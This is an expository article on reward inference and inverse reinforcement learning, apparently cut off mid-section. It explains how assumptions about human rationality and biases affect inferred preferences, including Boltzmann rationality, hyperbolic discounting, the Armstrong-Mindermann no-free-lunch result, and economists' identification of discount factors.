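# Learning human decision algorithms from choices in reward inference

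## What does reward inference assume about how people decide?

Reward inference estimates what a person wants from their behaviour, such as their routes through a city, purchases, moves in a game, or judgements about which of two options is better. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, action or option to represent how much the person wants it. Economists use these estimates to predict how people would respond to a new tax, psychologists use them to describe individuals, and computer scientists use them to give machines goals that nobody knows how to specify directly.

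Behaviour is evidence of what people want only if the observer has some view of how wants lead to behaviour. Most methods assume that people do what serves them best, apart from random slips. The alternative is to use behaviour to learn both what people want and how they actually decide, including their shortcuts, limits and systematic errors.

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a situation in which someone acts again and again and each action affects what comes next. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it, an MDP consists of

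- a set of states and a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a reward function $R$;
- a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the later they come.

For a driver, the states might be junctions and the actions turns, and the reward might be negative for each minute and each toll. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. An optimal policy maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, the discounted sum of rewards over time.

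Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works with MDPs, searches for a good policy given a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from sequences of actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", so IRL assumed from the start that people choose optimally. Economists had studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they have arrived at much the same mathematics and that both assume the person is rational. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the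 quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### Boltzmann rationality

Strict optimality is too brittle to use on people. If a model gives every suboptimal action a probability of zero, one wrong turn is enough to rule out the driver's true reward function. The standard repair is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more likely but every action is possible:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

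Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ is the rationality constant. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows their choices approach optimality. If two options differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$, about 90% with $\beta = 2.2$, and more than 99% with $\beta = 5$.

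To get from choices back to values, the observer takes the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(b \mid s)} = \beta\,\big[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)\big]$$

So the observer can find the difference in value between two actions by counting how often the person takes each, taking the log of the ratio, and dividing by $\beta$. This gives only differences, not absolute levels. The scale is also undetermined, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) follow the usual convention for a closely related model by fixing the constant at 1 and reading rewards in the resulting units.

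Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, uses the same formula. People compare pairs of model outputs, and a reward model learns from their choices. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the usual form here also amounts to a rationality constant of 1. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead lets the constant vary with how reliable each judgement is likely to be.

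### Planners and decision algorithms

Boltzmann rationality is one example of a planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner describes everything about the person's rationality, irrationality and biases, and the reward function describes what they want. For a given environment, the two together determine what the person will do.

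A planner specifies which choices a person makes, but not how the person arrives at them. The step-by-step process is the decision algorithm, and quite different algorithms can implement the same planner. For example, van der Laan and colleagues describe two ways to derive the exponential formula. In one, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. In the other, the person always takes the best action, but each action's value includes random, momentary likes and dislikes that the observer cannot see. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts another derivation, in which the person starts out indifferent and has limited energy for finding out which action is good.

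For a single choice between two options, these processes can produce exactly the same frequencies, so we could not tell them apart by observing that choice more times. Odd choices that come from hidden preferences are right for the person at that moment and need no correction, while those that come from limited effort are mistakes that the person would make less often with more time or better help.

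### How the assumption can reverse a preference

Random mistakes in people's choices do little harm to reward inference because they average out, but mistakes that always go the same way can lead an observer to infer the wrong reward.

Suppose a person can reach an option worth 1 to them in one step or an option worth 3 in several steps, and they don't discount later rewards. They look only one step ahead, so they ignore the far option and compare 1 with 0. They choose the near option nine times in ten, as the Boltzmann formula gives for values of 1 and 0 when $\beta$ is about 2.2.

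An observer watches these choices and assumes Boltzmann rationality with a constant of 1, which includes assuming that the person will act optimally after the current choice. The log odds are $\ln(0.9/0.1) = \ln 9$, or about 2.2, so the observer concludes that the near option is better by that amount, when it is actually worse by 2. More data of the same kind would only make the observer more certain of the wrong figure.

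Changing the constant does not help, because no positive value makes the inferred advantage of the near option negative. The advantage falls to 1 with $\beta = 2.2$, the person's actual constant, and to 0.22 with $\beta = 10$. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that, in a similar model, a demonstrator whose randomness differs from what the learner assumes looks like one with a rescaled reward. The mistake here is about how far ahead the person looks, and the formula has no term for that.

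The observer's model also fits the data perfectly, since it predicts nine near choices in ten. Its error appears only when the situation changes. If both options are one step away, the person compares 1 with 3 and takes the 3 in 81 cases out of 82, but the observer still expects them to take the 1 nine times in ten. Even an observer who knew the person's planner exactly would learn nothing about the far option's value from the original choices, because that value had no influence on them.

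How much this matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that someone who uses IRL only to imitate behaviour needn't care whether the inferred preferences are the true ones, so long as they help the imitation. Accuracy matters far more when the goal is to learn what a person values, perhaps in order to help them get it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what this person values.

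### Beliefs, foresight and probabilities

An optimal planner can be written as one equation, the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the states that may follow it:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, treat biases as changes to the parts of this equation. An optimal planner starts with all values at zero and applies the equation repeatedly until they converge. A person with a planning depth of $h$ applies it only $h$ times, and so counts only rewards up to $h$ steps away. The person in the example above has a depth of one. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, cite evidence that people plan less deeply under time pressure and may stop exploring a line of action once they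 foresee a large loss on it. Standard IRL instead assumes that people add up reward over the whole future.

Misjudged probabilities can be modelled by changing $P$. To model people who overestimate their control over chance events, Chan and colleagues raise each probability to a power $n$ and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. If an action works with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2, then with $n = 2$ the person acts as if it worked 94% of the time. With $n$ below 1, the person treats the outcomes as closer to equally likely than they are. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated both errors in a navigation task where every move might slip sideways. The overconfident agent took the shortest path, beside a region of heavy penalties, and the underconfident agent took a long detour. An observer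 who assumed that both agents judged the probabilities accurately would probably conclude that the first hardly minded the penalties and the second minded them a great deal, even if both minded them equally.

People can also be wrong about the present state of the world. Someone who wants noodles might walk across town to a noodle shop without knowing that it closed last week. An observer who assumes the person knew about the closure has to find some other reason for the walk. Evans and colleagues handle this by modeling the person as having a probability distribution over states, which the person updates on what they see. The observer infers that distribution along with the preferences.

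### Hyperbolic discounting

An MDP multiplies the value of a reward by the discount rate $\gamma$ for every step of delay, which is called exponential discounting. Whether someone prefers 100 dollars on one day or 110 dollars on the next therefore depends only on whether $110\gamma$ exceeds 100, no matter how far off the two days are.

People often don't behave this way. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, an economics working paper, refers to a large literature in which people discount money hyperbolically, with a steep fall in value over short delays and a much gentler one later on. In the simplest version a reward at a delay of $d$ days keeps a fraction $1/(1+d)$ of its value. Evans and colleagues use this version to illustrate a reversal of preference, and the arithmetic is short:

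| Days until the earlier payment | Present value of 100 dollars | Present value of 110 dollars a day later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 55 | 100 dollars |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | neither |
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | 110 dollars |

If asked today to choose between 100 dollars on day 30 and 110 dollars on day 31, the person prefers to wait for the 110. The two options are equally attractive nine days before the first payment, and when day 30 arrives the person takes the 100. A discount that halves the value of money after one day is far too steep to be realistic. The general form $1/(1+kd)$, where $d$ is the delay in days, lets the steepness $k$ vary, and for these two sums the preference reverses whenever $k$ is above 0.1.

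What such a person does depends on both their discount curve and how they expect to choose later. Evans and colleagues distinguish two types of agent. A naive agent wrongly expects its future self to value the options just as it does now. A sophisticated agent predicts its future choices correctly, including the ones it would now rather not make. In their example, both agents want to eat at a vegetarian cafe, and the shortest route passes a donut shop. The naive agent takes the short route, gets close to the donuts and gives in. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would give in too, so it takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

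A sophisticated agent is still biased toward the present, as *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) explains, but it has a reason to commit itself in advance. On day 0 the sophisticated agent in the table values the later payment at 21 cents more than the earlier one, so it would pay up to 21 cents to make the choice of the later payment binding. The naive agent sees no need to do so. Real people do pay for commitment. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) mentions people who hire a personal trainer to force them out of bed at six in the morning, which would make no sense if they could follow through on the previous day's plan by themselves.

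### What the observer can do

The simplest option is to keep assuming that people are rational with some random noise. This adds only one parameter, the algorithms are mature, and it may be close enough where people are practised and well informed, as on a daily commute. It fails where errors are systematic. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If we assume the student is noisily rational, they might have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. Random noise doesn't favour either error, so the assumption gives no grounds for choosing between these explanations.

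Another approach is to assume a particular bias and correct for it. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take can make sense of the student's behaviour, but the observer has to choose the right bias. Shah and colleagues note that someone who attributed the behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Even textbook examples of bias are open to dispute. In a working paper on choices over time, Enke and his co-authors gave people problems with the same structure as delayed payments but with all the money paid immediately, and the same anomalies appeared. Part of what looks like impatience therefore seems to come from difficulty with the calculation, and they found that ignoring this severely inflates estimates of present bias.

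The remaining option is to learn how the person decides from data, which avoids having to name the bias in advance. The person might plan over a short horizon, distort probabilities, compare options by a rule of thumb, or do something psychologists have not yet described. Rawat and Rust report relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a flexible enough model of how the person decides can reconcile any behaviour with any reward function, so the observer still has to assume something. Shah and colleagues tried assuming that the person is close to optimal and, separately, that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

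## Can behaviour alone reveal both what people want and how they decide?

In a 2015 essay called *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what someone would do in every possible situation. The observer's task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The problem is "easy" only in that the observer has all the data and computing time it needs. Christiano thought it was still wide open, even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

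Accuracy, the usual test of a model, doesn't help here because the table already predicts the person perfectly. An assistant that copies the table will do exactly as well as the person. To do better, it has to identify which of the person's choices were mistakes. Christiano concluded that the model of human error is "the main affair" in reward inference. He accepted that a crude model is enough for driving from one place to another, but doubted that it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

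### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann turned this worry into a theorem. They too assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy $\pi$ and how the environment works. For simplicity, the policy picks one definite action in each state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ are compatible with the policy if $p(R) = \pi$, meaning someone with that planner and reward function would do exactly what this person does.

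The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. The proof is that one such planner returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour on its own therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out a planner only if no reward function would make that planner produce $\pi$.

A planner that ignores rewards may look like a cheat, but there are others. Take someone who makes two choices. At the supermarket they buy fruit rather than chocolate, and at the vending machine at work they buy chocolate rather than fruit. Most of us would guess that they prefer to eat fruit and give in to temptation when they can eat the chocolate straight away. Here are five explanations of what they do, with each pair of rewards giving fruit first and chocolate second:

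| Explanation | Planner | Rewards at the supermarket | Rewards at the machine | Better snack at the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Highest reward at the supermarket, always chocolate at the machine | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Fruit |
| Indifferent | Always fruit at the supermarket, always chocolate at the machine | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Either |
| Greedy | Highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Chocolate |
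| Anti-greedy | Lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Fruit |
| Temptation, negated | Lowest reward at the supermarket, always chocolate at the machine | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Chocolate |

All five predict the same purchases, but they disagree about which snack would be better for the person.

The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, can be constructed for any policy $\pi$. The indifferent planner $p_\pi$ always follows $\pi$, and is paired with a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and is paired with a reward function $R_\pi$ that is 1 for the action the person actually takes and 0 for any other, so under this explanation the person never makes a mistake. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and is paired with $-R_\pi$, so every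 choice the person makes is the worst available.

The ambiguity also applies to manipulation. If a manipulative advert gets people to buy a product, an observer can conclude either that they are rational and now want the product, or that their wants are unchanged and the advert has overridden their judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both accounts are compatible with the same purchases.

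People's real choices vary from one occasion to the next, but this doesn't rescue the observer. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for comparisons between pairs of options, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its model, the log odds of choosing A over B are

$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,(v_A - v_B) + \eta$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the rewards, $\beta$ is how much attention the person pays to them, and $\eta$ is a default leaning that has nothing to do with reward. Suppose someone picks A 80% of the time, which gives log odds of 1.39. With $\beta = 1$, A could be better by 1 with a default leaning of 0.39 towards it, or worse by 1 with a leaning of 2.39. Any other rewards would fit as well, given a suitable default for each pair. Collecting more comparisons only measures the 80% more precisely. A prior over rewards doesn't solve the problem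 either, because the data favour none of these explanations over the others.

### Why more situations do not help

IRL researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some doubt about rewards even when the observer knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result for a Boltzmann-style planner with known transitions and discounting. Behaviour determines the reward function only up to a potential, an arbitrary number $h(s)$ attached to each state. The following reward function leads to the same policy as $R$ for any choice of $h$:

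$$R_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The extra terms cancel along any path, except for a fixed amount at the start that no choice can change. The person gains $\gamma h(s')$ on reaching the next state and loses $h(s')$ one step later, which discounting reduces to $\gamma h(s')$.

This ambiguity is fairly mild, and new environments can remove it. The cancellation depends on the transition probabilities, so a potential that has no effect on choices in one environment generally affects them in another. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transitions are enough to identify the reward function up to a constant.

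That proof needs a known planner. When the planner is unknown too, each new situation adds another unknown. If our snacker visits a friend, is offered both snacks and takes the fruit, the indifferent planner gains a rule for friends' houses, and the greedy explanation gains a reward of 1 for taking fruit there. Even if the observer watched the person in every environment, we could treat them all as one large environment, and the theorem would apply to it.

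### How badly an assistant could do

An assistant that cannot tell what someone wants might look for a policy that does reasonably well whatever the answer is. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Everitt and colleagues published in 2017 to show how little this can achieve. The regret of a policy is the value lost by following it instead of the best policy for the true reward function. For any policy $\pi$ that the assistant follows, and any starting state,

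$$\max_{R}\, \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R}\, \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

In words, some possible reward function makes the assistant's policy at least half as bad as the worst outcome that any policy could produce.

Some reward function $R$ has the widest gap, $G$, between its best and worst policies. No policy's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best policy, can exceed $G$ under any reward function. Under $-R$ the order of policies reverses, so the worst becomes the best. Any policy's regret under $R$ and its regret under $-R$ therefore add up to exactly $G$, and at least one of them is $G/2$ or more. For a single choice between fruit and chocolate, with one worth 1 and the other −1, $G$ is 2. An assistant that always offers fruit risks a regret of 2, and one that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 whichever the person prefers.

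This is a worst-case bound and does not give the probability of disaster. It makes no distinction in plausibility between wanting to be miserable and wanting to be happy, so anyone who thinks some reward functions are more plausible than others can expect to do better. It remains unclear where those judgements would come from, if not from behaviour.

### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

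Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor, does not let us infer both what people want and how they decide from their behaviour. This preference usually does resolve impossibility results of this kind. Any set of measurements is consistent with endless scientific theories, for example, and scientists manage by discarding the contrived ones.

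The complexity of a planner-reward pair is measured here by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This measure does not eliminate the indifferent planner, even though a list of everything a human being would do in every situation is enormous. Every compatible pair has to generate that same behaviour, so a degenerate pair can reuse another pair's program. To build the indifferent pair, one starts with the shortest program for any compatible pair and adds an instruction to run its planner on its reward function, which yields the policy. One then adds an instruction to follow that policy whatever the reward, and attaches a reward of zero. These additions are equally short however complicated the person is.

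In general the construction needs six basic operations:

- attach the zero reward function to a planner;
- attach the greedy planner to a reward function;
- apply a planner to a reward function to get a policy;
- negate both the planner and the reward function;
- turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always follows it;
- turn a policy into the reward function $R_\pi$.

Chains of these operations convert any compatible pair into each of the three degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language $c$-reasonable if these conversions and the negation each lengthen the shortest program for a pair by at most $c$ bits. In such a language, if the simplest compatible pair takes $K$ bits, each degenerate pair takes at most $K + c$. If $K$ were a billion and $c$ were 200, all three would be within 200 bits of the shortest possible explanation.

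Negation causes a separate problem. Given any reward function, the negative of a planner, $-p$, produces the behaviour that $p$ would produce for the opposite reward function, so $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. If a sensible pair is compatible with someone's behaviour, so is the pair in which they want the opposite and pursue it in exactly the wrong way. Negating twice restores the original, so neither pair can be more than $c$ bits longer than the other.

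### What the proofs leave open

The results on degenerate pairs and negation hold for any policy, provided the language is $c$-reasonable. They do not show that the degenerate pairs are simpler than the sensible one. If the sensible pair were the shortest, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, and an observer who always chose the shortest explanation would get the right answer. Even a small difference in length can matter a great deal, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. An explanation 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely.

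So the claim that Occam's razor picks out the wrong pair needs another premise, that the sensible pair is well above the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and offer mostly qualitative arguments for it. They first point out that a full account of human bias would contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the policy is complex too, because how much people pay after thinking of a number is part of their behaviour, and every compatible pair has to reproduce it.

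Armstrong and Mindermann's argument from disagreement is better, because it concerns information that the policy lacks. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a standard puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If judges differ in how they divide the same behaviour into what a person wants and how that person decides, then any one division contains information about the judge as well as the person. Armstrong and Mindermann also count it as suggestive, though not conclusive, that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make this division without finding one.

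The shortest program for human behaviour might still be organised in roughly the sensible way, for example if brains compute how good each option is and then distort the result in a few regular ways. Christiano thought this unlikely, and described human decisions as the product of a complicated mess of interacting processes. He added that if there were a principled answer to what the brain optimises, it would probably be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's preferences. Whether Occam's razor would work therefore depends partly on facts about brains that nobody has established.

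The negation result doesn't depend on the conjecture. A sensible pair may be a few bits shorter than its negation in a language whose built-in search looks for the highest value, but longer in one whose search looks for the lowest. An observer who used length to choose between them would be relying on a convention of the notation rather than anything the person did.

### Objections to the simplicity result

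The result's dependence on a programming language is a real limitation. It would be false in a language we invented so that the program for the sensible pair was the single symbol 0 and the program for every other pair took a million pages. The shortest programs for the same pair in any two languages differ in length by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language. However, only someone who already knew the sensible pair could design a language that abbreviates it, so designing one can't help us discover what people want.

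Penalising running time as well as length doesn't remove the indifferent pair, which takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy pair looks slow, because it has to work out what the person would do once for each action it compares. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a planner that reads the reward function's source code, detects that it has the form $R_\pi$, and runs the policy only once. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, also fails, because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring them to be about equally complex would exclude these three pairs, but a mixture could still qualify, such as one that is indifferent in half of all states and greedy in the rest.

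Some critics reply that the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally well to physics. A physicist could propose empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that happens. This seems fair for prediction, and nobody disputes that Occam's razor helps to predict behaviour. But someone who wants to help a person discards the planner and pursues the reward by better means, so two planner-reward pairs with identical predictions can lead to opposite actions.

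### Normative assumptions

People work out each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people as well, so to do this people must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which they did not get from observation. Examples would be that people are at least roughly rational, or that hardly anyone wants to be in pain.

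An appendix to their paper illustrates one kind of assumption with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, has judged from his manner that he has the tens, and wants to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and Alice is rational under either explanation.

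The appendix then supposes that we can read Alice's decision algorithm. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the algorithm seems to show which Alice we are dealing with, even though both make the same call, provided that a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents that probability. Nothing in a human brain is labelled, so we would have to assume which activity counts as an estimate and which as a wish. We could also watch Alice when she knows what Bob holds, as the paper acknowledges, but we would need many assumptions about people to interpret what she did.

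*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) sets out a hopeful scenario and a gloomy one for how many assumptions would be enough. In the hopeful scenario, people label a few examples of biases, beliefs and preferences, and an algorithm learns the categories well enough from these to learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. Without the labels, it could treat everything ever written about human preferences as just more behaviour to predict. In the gloomy scenario, the categories are too tangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong argues that the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay is formally very close to a matter of taste, and has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. The algorithm would then make mistakes on cases the labels didn't cover, and greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories would be poorly defined. Sammy Martin,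 commenting on the essay, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since some biases affect the two differently. This could reduce the number of labels needed, but the algorithm would still have to assume that a difference between the two reflects bias and not a change in what people want.

Weak assumptions let an observer infer little. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning what to do, and assumes only that their average regret shrinks to zero over time. In general, the observer can learn the person's preferred action in each state, but not how they rank the others. If the person is also Boltzmann-rational, the paper can bound the error in the inferred rewards, but a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know the value of every action exactly. Shah and colleagues chose assumptions between these extremes.

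### How economists separate wants, beliefs and patience

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice face a narrower version of the same problem because they usually assume that people optimise. They ask whether choices can reveal rewards, beliefs about what each action leads to, and the discount rate $\gamma$, which they call the discount factor. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) credits Rust with showing in 1994 that the discount factor is not identified without further restrictions.

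Behaviour alone may not reveal both, because a model can have more unknowns than the observed choices can determine. With two states and two actions, the observer sees two numbers, the probability of choosing the first action in each state. The model has nine unknowns: four rewards, four transition probabilities and a discount factor. Economists close the gap by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities (rational expectations), fixing the discount factor in advance, and treating the reward of one action in every state as known.

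Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption about that one action can give wrong rewards and wrong forecasts even when the model fits the observed choices perfectly. In their extreme example, the observer sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. This always fits, and it makes the expected value of the future the same in every state, so the person has no reason to look ahead. The result is nearly the same as the greedy pair, except that it allows for random choice. Some forecasts are the same whatever reward is assumed for that action, and Rawat and Rust cite work on which ones.

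Knowing one part of the model can reveal another. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Anderson and colleagues (2025) inferred what professional tennis players believe about their own serves by reasonably assuming that a server wants to win the game.

*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) shows what is needed to recover the discount factor. In its example, a firm decides at each date whether to repair a machine. Without a repair, the probability that the machine is worn at the next date is 0.25 if it is in good condition now and 0.75 if it is worn now. A repair lowers each probability by 0.20. If the firm seldom repairs, repairs may be expensive or the firm may care little about the future.

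The log odds of repair at date $t$, written $L_t$, are the immediate payoff from repairing plus $\gamma d v_{t+1}$. Here $d = -0.20$ is the effect of a repair on the chance of wear, and $v_{t+1}$ is the value of having a worn machine rather than a good one at the next date. Comparing two dates with the machine in the same condition cancels the immediate payoff:

$$L_1 - L_2 = \gamma\, d\,(v_2 - v_3)$$

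Two unknowns remain, the discount factor and the change in $v$, so with two dates any discount factor fits. A third date supplies another equation of this kind, and the Bellman equation links the two changes in value. Substituting gives

$$L_1 - L_2 = \gamma\,\big[\,d\,(h_2 - h_3) + \rho\,(L_2 - L_3)\,\big]$$

where $\rho = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, and $h_t$ is the difference between a worn and a good machine in $-\ln(1 - p_t)$, with $p_t$ the probability of repair. The observer can now calculate everything except $\gamma$. In the example, the firm repairs a machine in good condition with probability 0.2515, 0.2719 and 0.3363 at the three dates. The left side is −0.1057 and the bracket is −0.1321, so the discount factor is 0.80.

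This is a real gain, but it depends on a lot of prior knowledge. The payoffs and transition probabilities must stay constant, and the observer must know those probabilities. The firm must believe them too, discount exponentially, and optimise apart from random shocks of a known form. Its behaviour must also change over time, because if the repair rates were the same at every date, both sides of the equation would be zero and every discount factor would fit. Liu and Lin note that An and colleagues (2021) had used the same equations to do the reverse, fixing the discount factor and solving for the firm's beliefs.

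Even if an agent is assumed to have rational expectations, its behaviour does not determine all of its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that chooses optimally between two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of both on its present patients. They ask which treatment it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Two models of how blood pressure affects the disease fit everything observed so far but imply different best treatments for the new patients. With outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the system might think the second treatment is better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4.

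If the economists' model includes a bias, that bias must also be inferred from people's choices. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study sophisticated agents with present bias. To separate this bias from ordinary discounting, they use exclusion restrictions, which assume that certain differences between situations leave immediate payoffs unchanged, so any difference in choices must reflect future payoffs. The data then usually identify both discount factors, but estimating them precisely is hard. They say this is because the restrictions do not capture preference reversals, the defining feature of present bias, well.

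## Does modelling a known bias improve the inferred reward?

Reward inference needs assumptions that behaviour alone cannot supply. One way to supply them is to choose a bias, such as hyperbolic discounting or overconfidence, and build it into the planner before inferring rewards. If the person has that bias, the results should be more accurate than if every odd choice were treated as a random mistake. This is hard to test because researchers can't observe a person's true reward function. Evans and colleagues compared their inferences with other people's judgements, and Chan and colleagues simulated people whose rewards they had chosen.

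### A biased person as a program

Evans and colleagues represented the person as a probabilistic program. Such a program makes random choices, and the language it is written in can work backwards from an output to the settings that probably produced it. Theirs has two functions that call each other. One picks an action with Boltzmann probabilities. The other computes the expected value of an action, and to do this it has to simulate the choices the person will make later:

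$$P(a \mid s, d) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathrm{EU}_d(s,a)}, \qquad \mathrm{EU}_d(s,a) = \frac{R(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $d$ is how many steps ahead the person is thinking, $k$ is the steepness of their discounting, and $a'$ is the action they expect to take in the next state $s'$. Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how the program draws $a'$. For a naive agent it uses a delay of $d+1$, as if the later self would still discount from today's standpoint, while for a sophisticated agent it resets the delay to 0, which is the delay the later self will actually face. A fuller version adds the uncertain beliefs described earlier, so the person can be wrong about which restaurants are open.

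The observer does not know the person's rewards or beliefs, whether or how they discount, or the values of $k$ and $\beta$. Evans and colleagues gave each quantity a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the continuous ones into a grid, and applied Bayes' rule to every combination. The resulting joint posterior shows which rewards go with which beliefs and biases.

A small example shows why the quantities have to be inferred together. Suppose a donut is worth 10 to someone, a meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth $C$, and $k = 1$. One donut shop is three steps away. In another direction, a second branch is four steps away and the cafe is three steps beyond it. At the start, the person compares $10/4 = 2.5$ for the nearer donut with $C/8$ for the cafe, so they head for the cafe if $C$ is above 20. At the door of the second branch, they compare 10 with $C/4$ and give in if $C$ is below 40.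 An observer who sees a naive person ignore the nearer branch and then stop at the farther one can infer that $C$ is between 20 and 40, so the person values the cafe meal at least twice as much as the donut they ate. With $k = 0.2$, the same walk would imply that $C$ is between 15 and 16, so the observer can't infer the reward without also inferring the steepness $k$.

In the original version, the two donut shops were identical and the observer assumed that the person knew which restaurants were open. The posterior then left two explanations for this walk, either very high noise or a naive agent who moderately prefers the cafe. Without that assumption, the long detour that avoids the donuts could also be explained by a closed noodle shop, because the person might have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

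### Two donuts and one vegetarian meal

In one set of three episodes, the same person goes to the donut shop twice and to the cafe once, taking the long way round to the cafe. An observer who allows only for random error infers that the person prefers donuts, because they chose donuts more often. The observer must then treat the cafe trip as an unlikely mistake, since each step of the detour is a separate error. Explaining so many errors requires assuming a lot of noise, which makes any prediction of the person's next choice uncertain.

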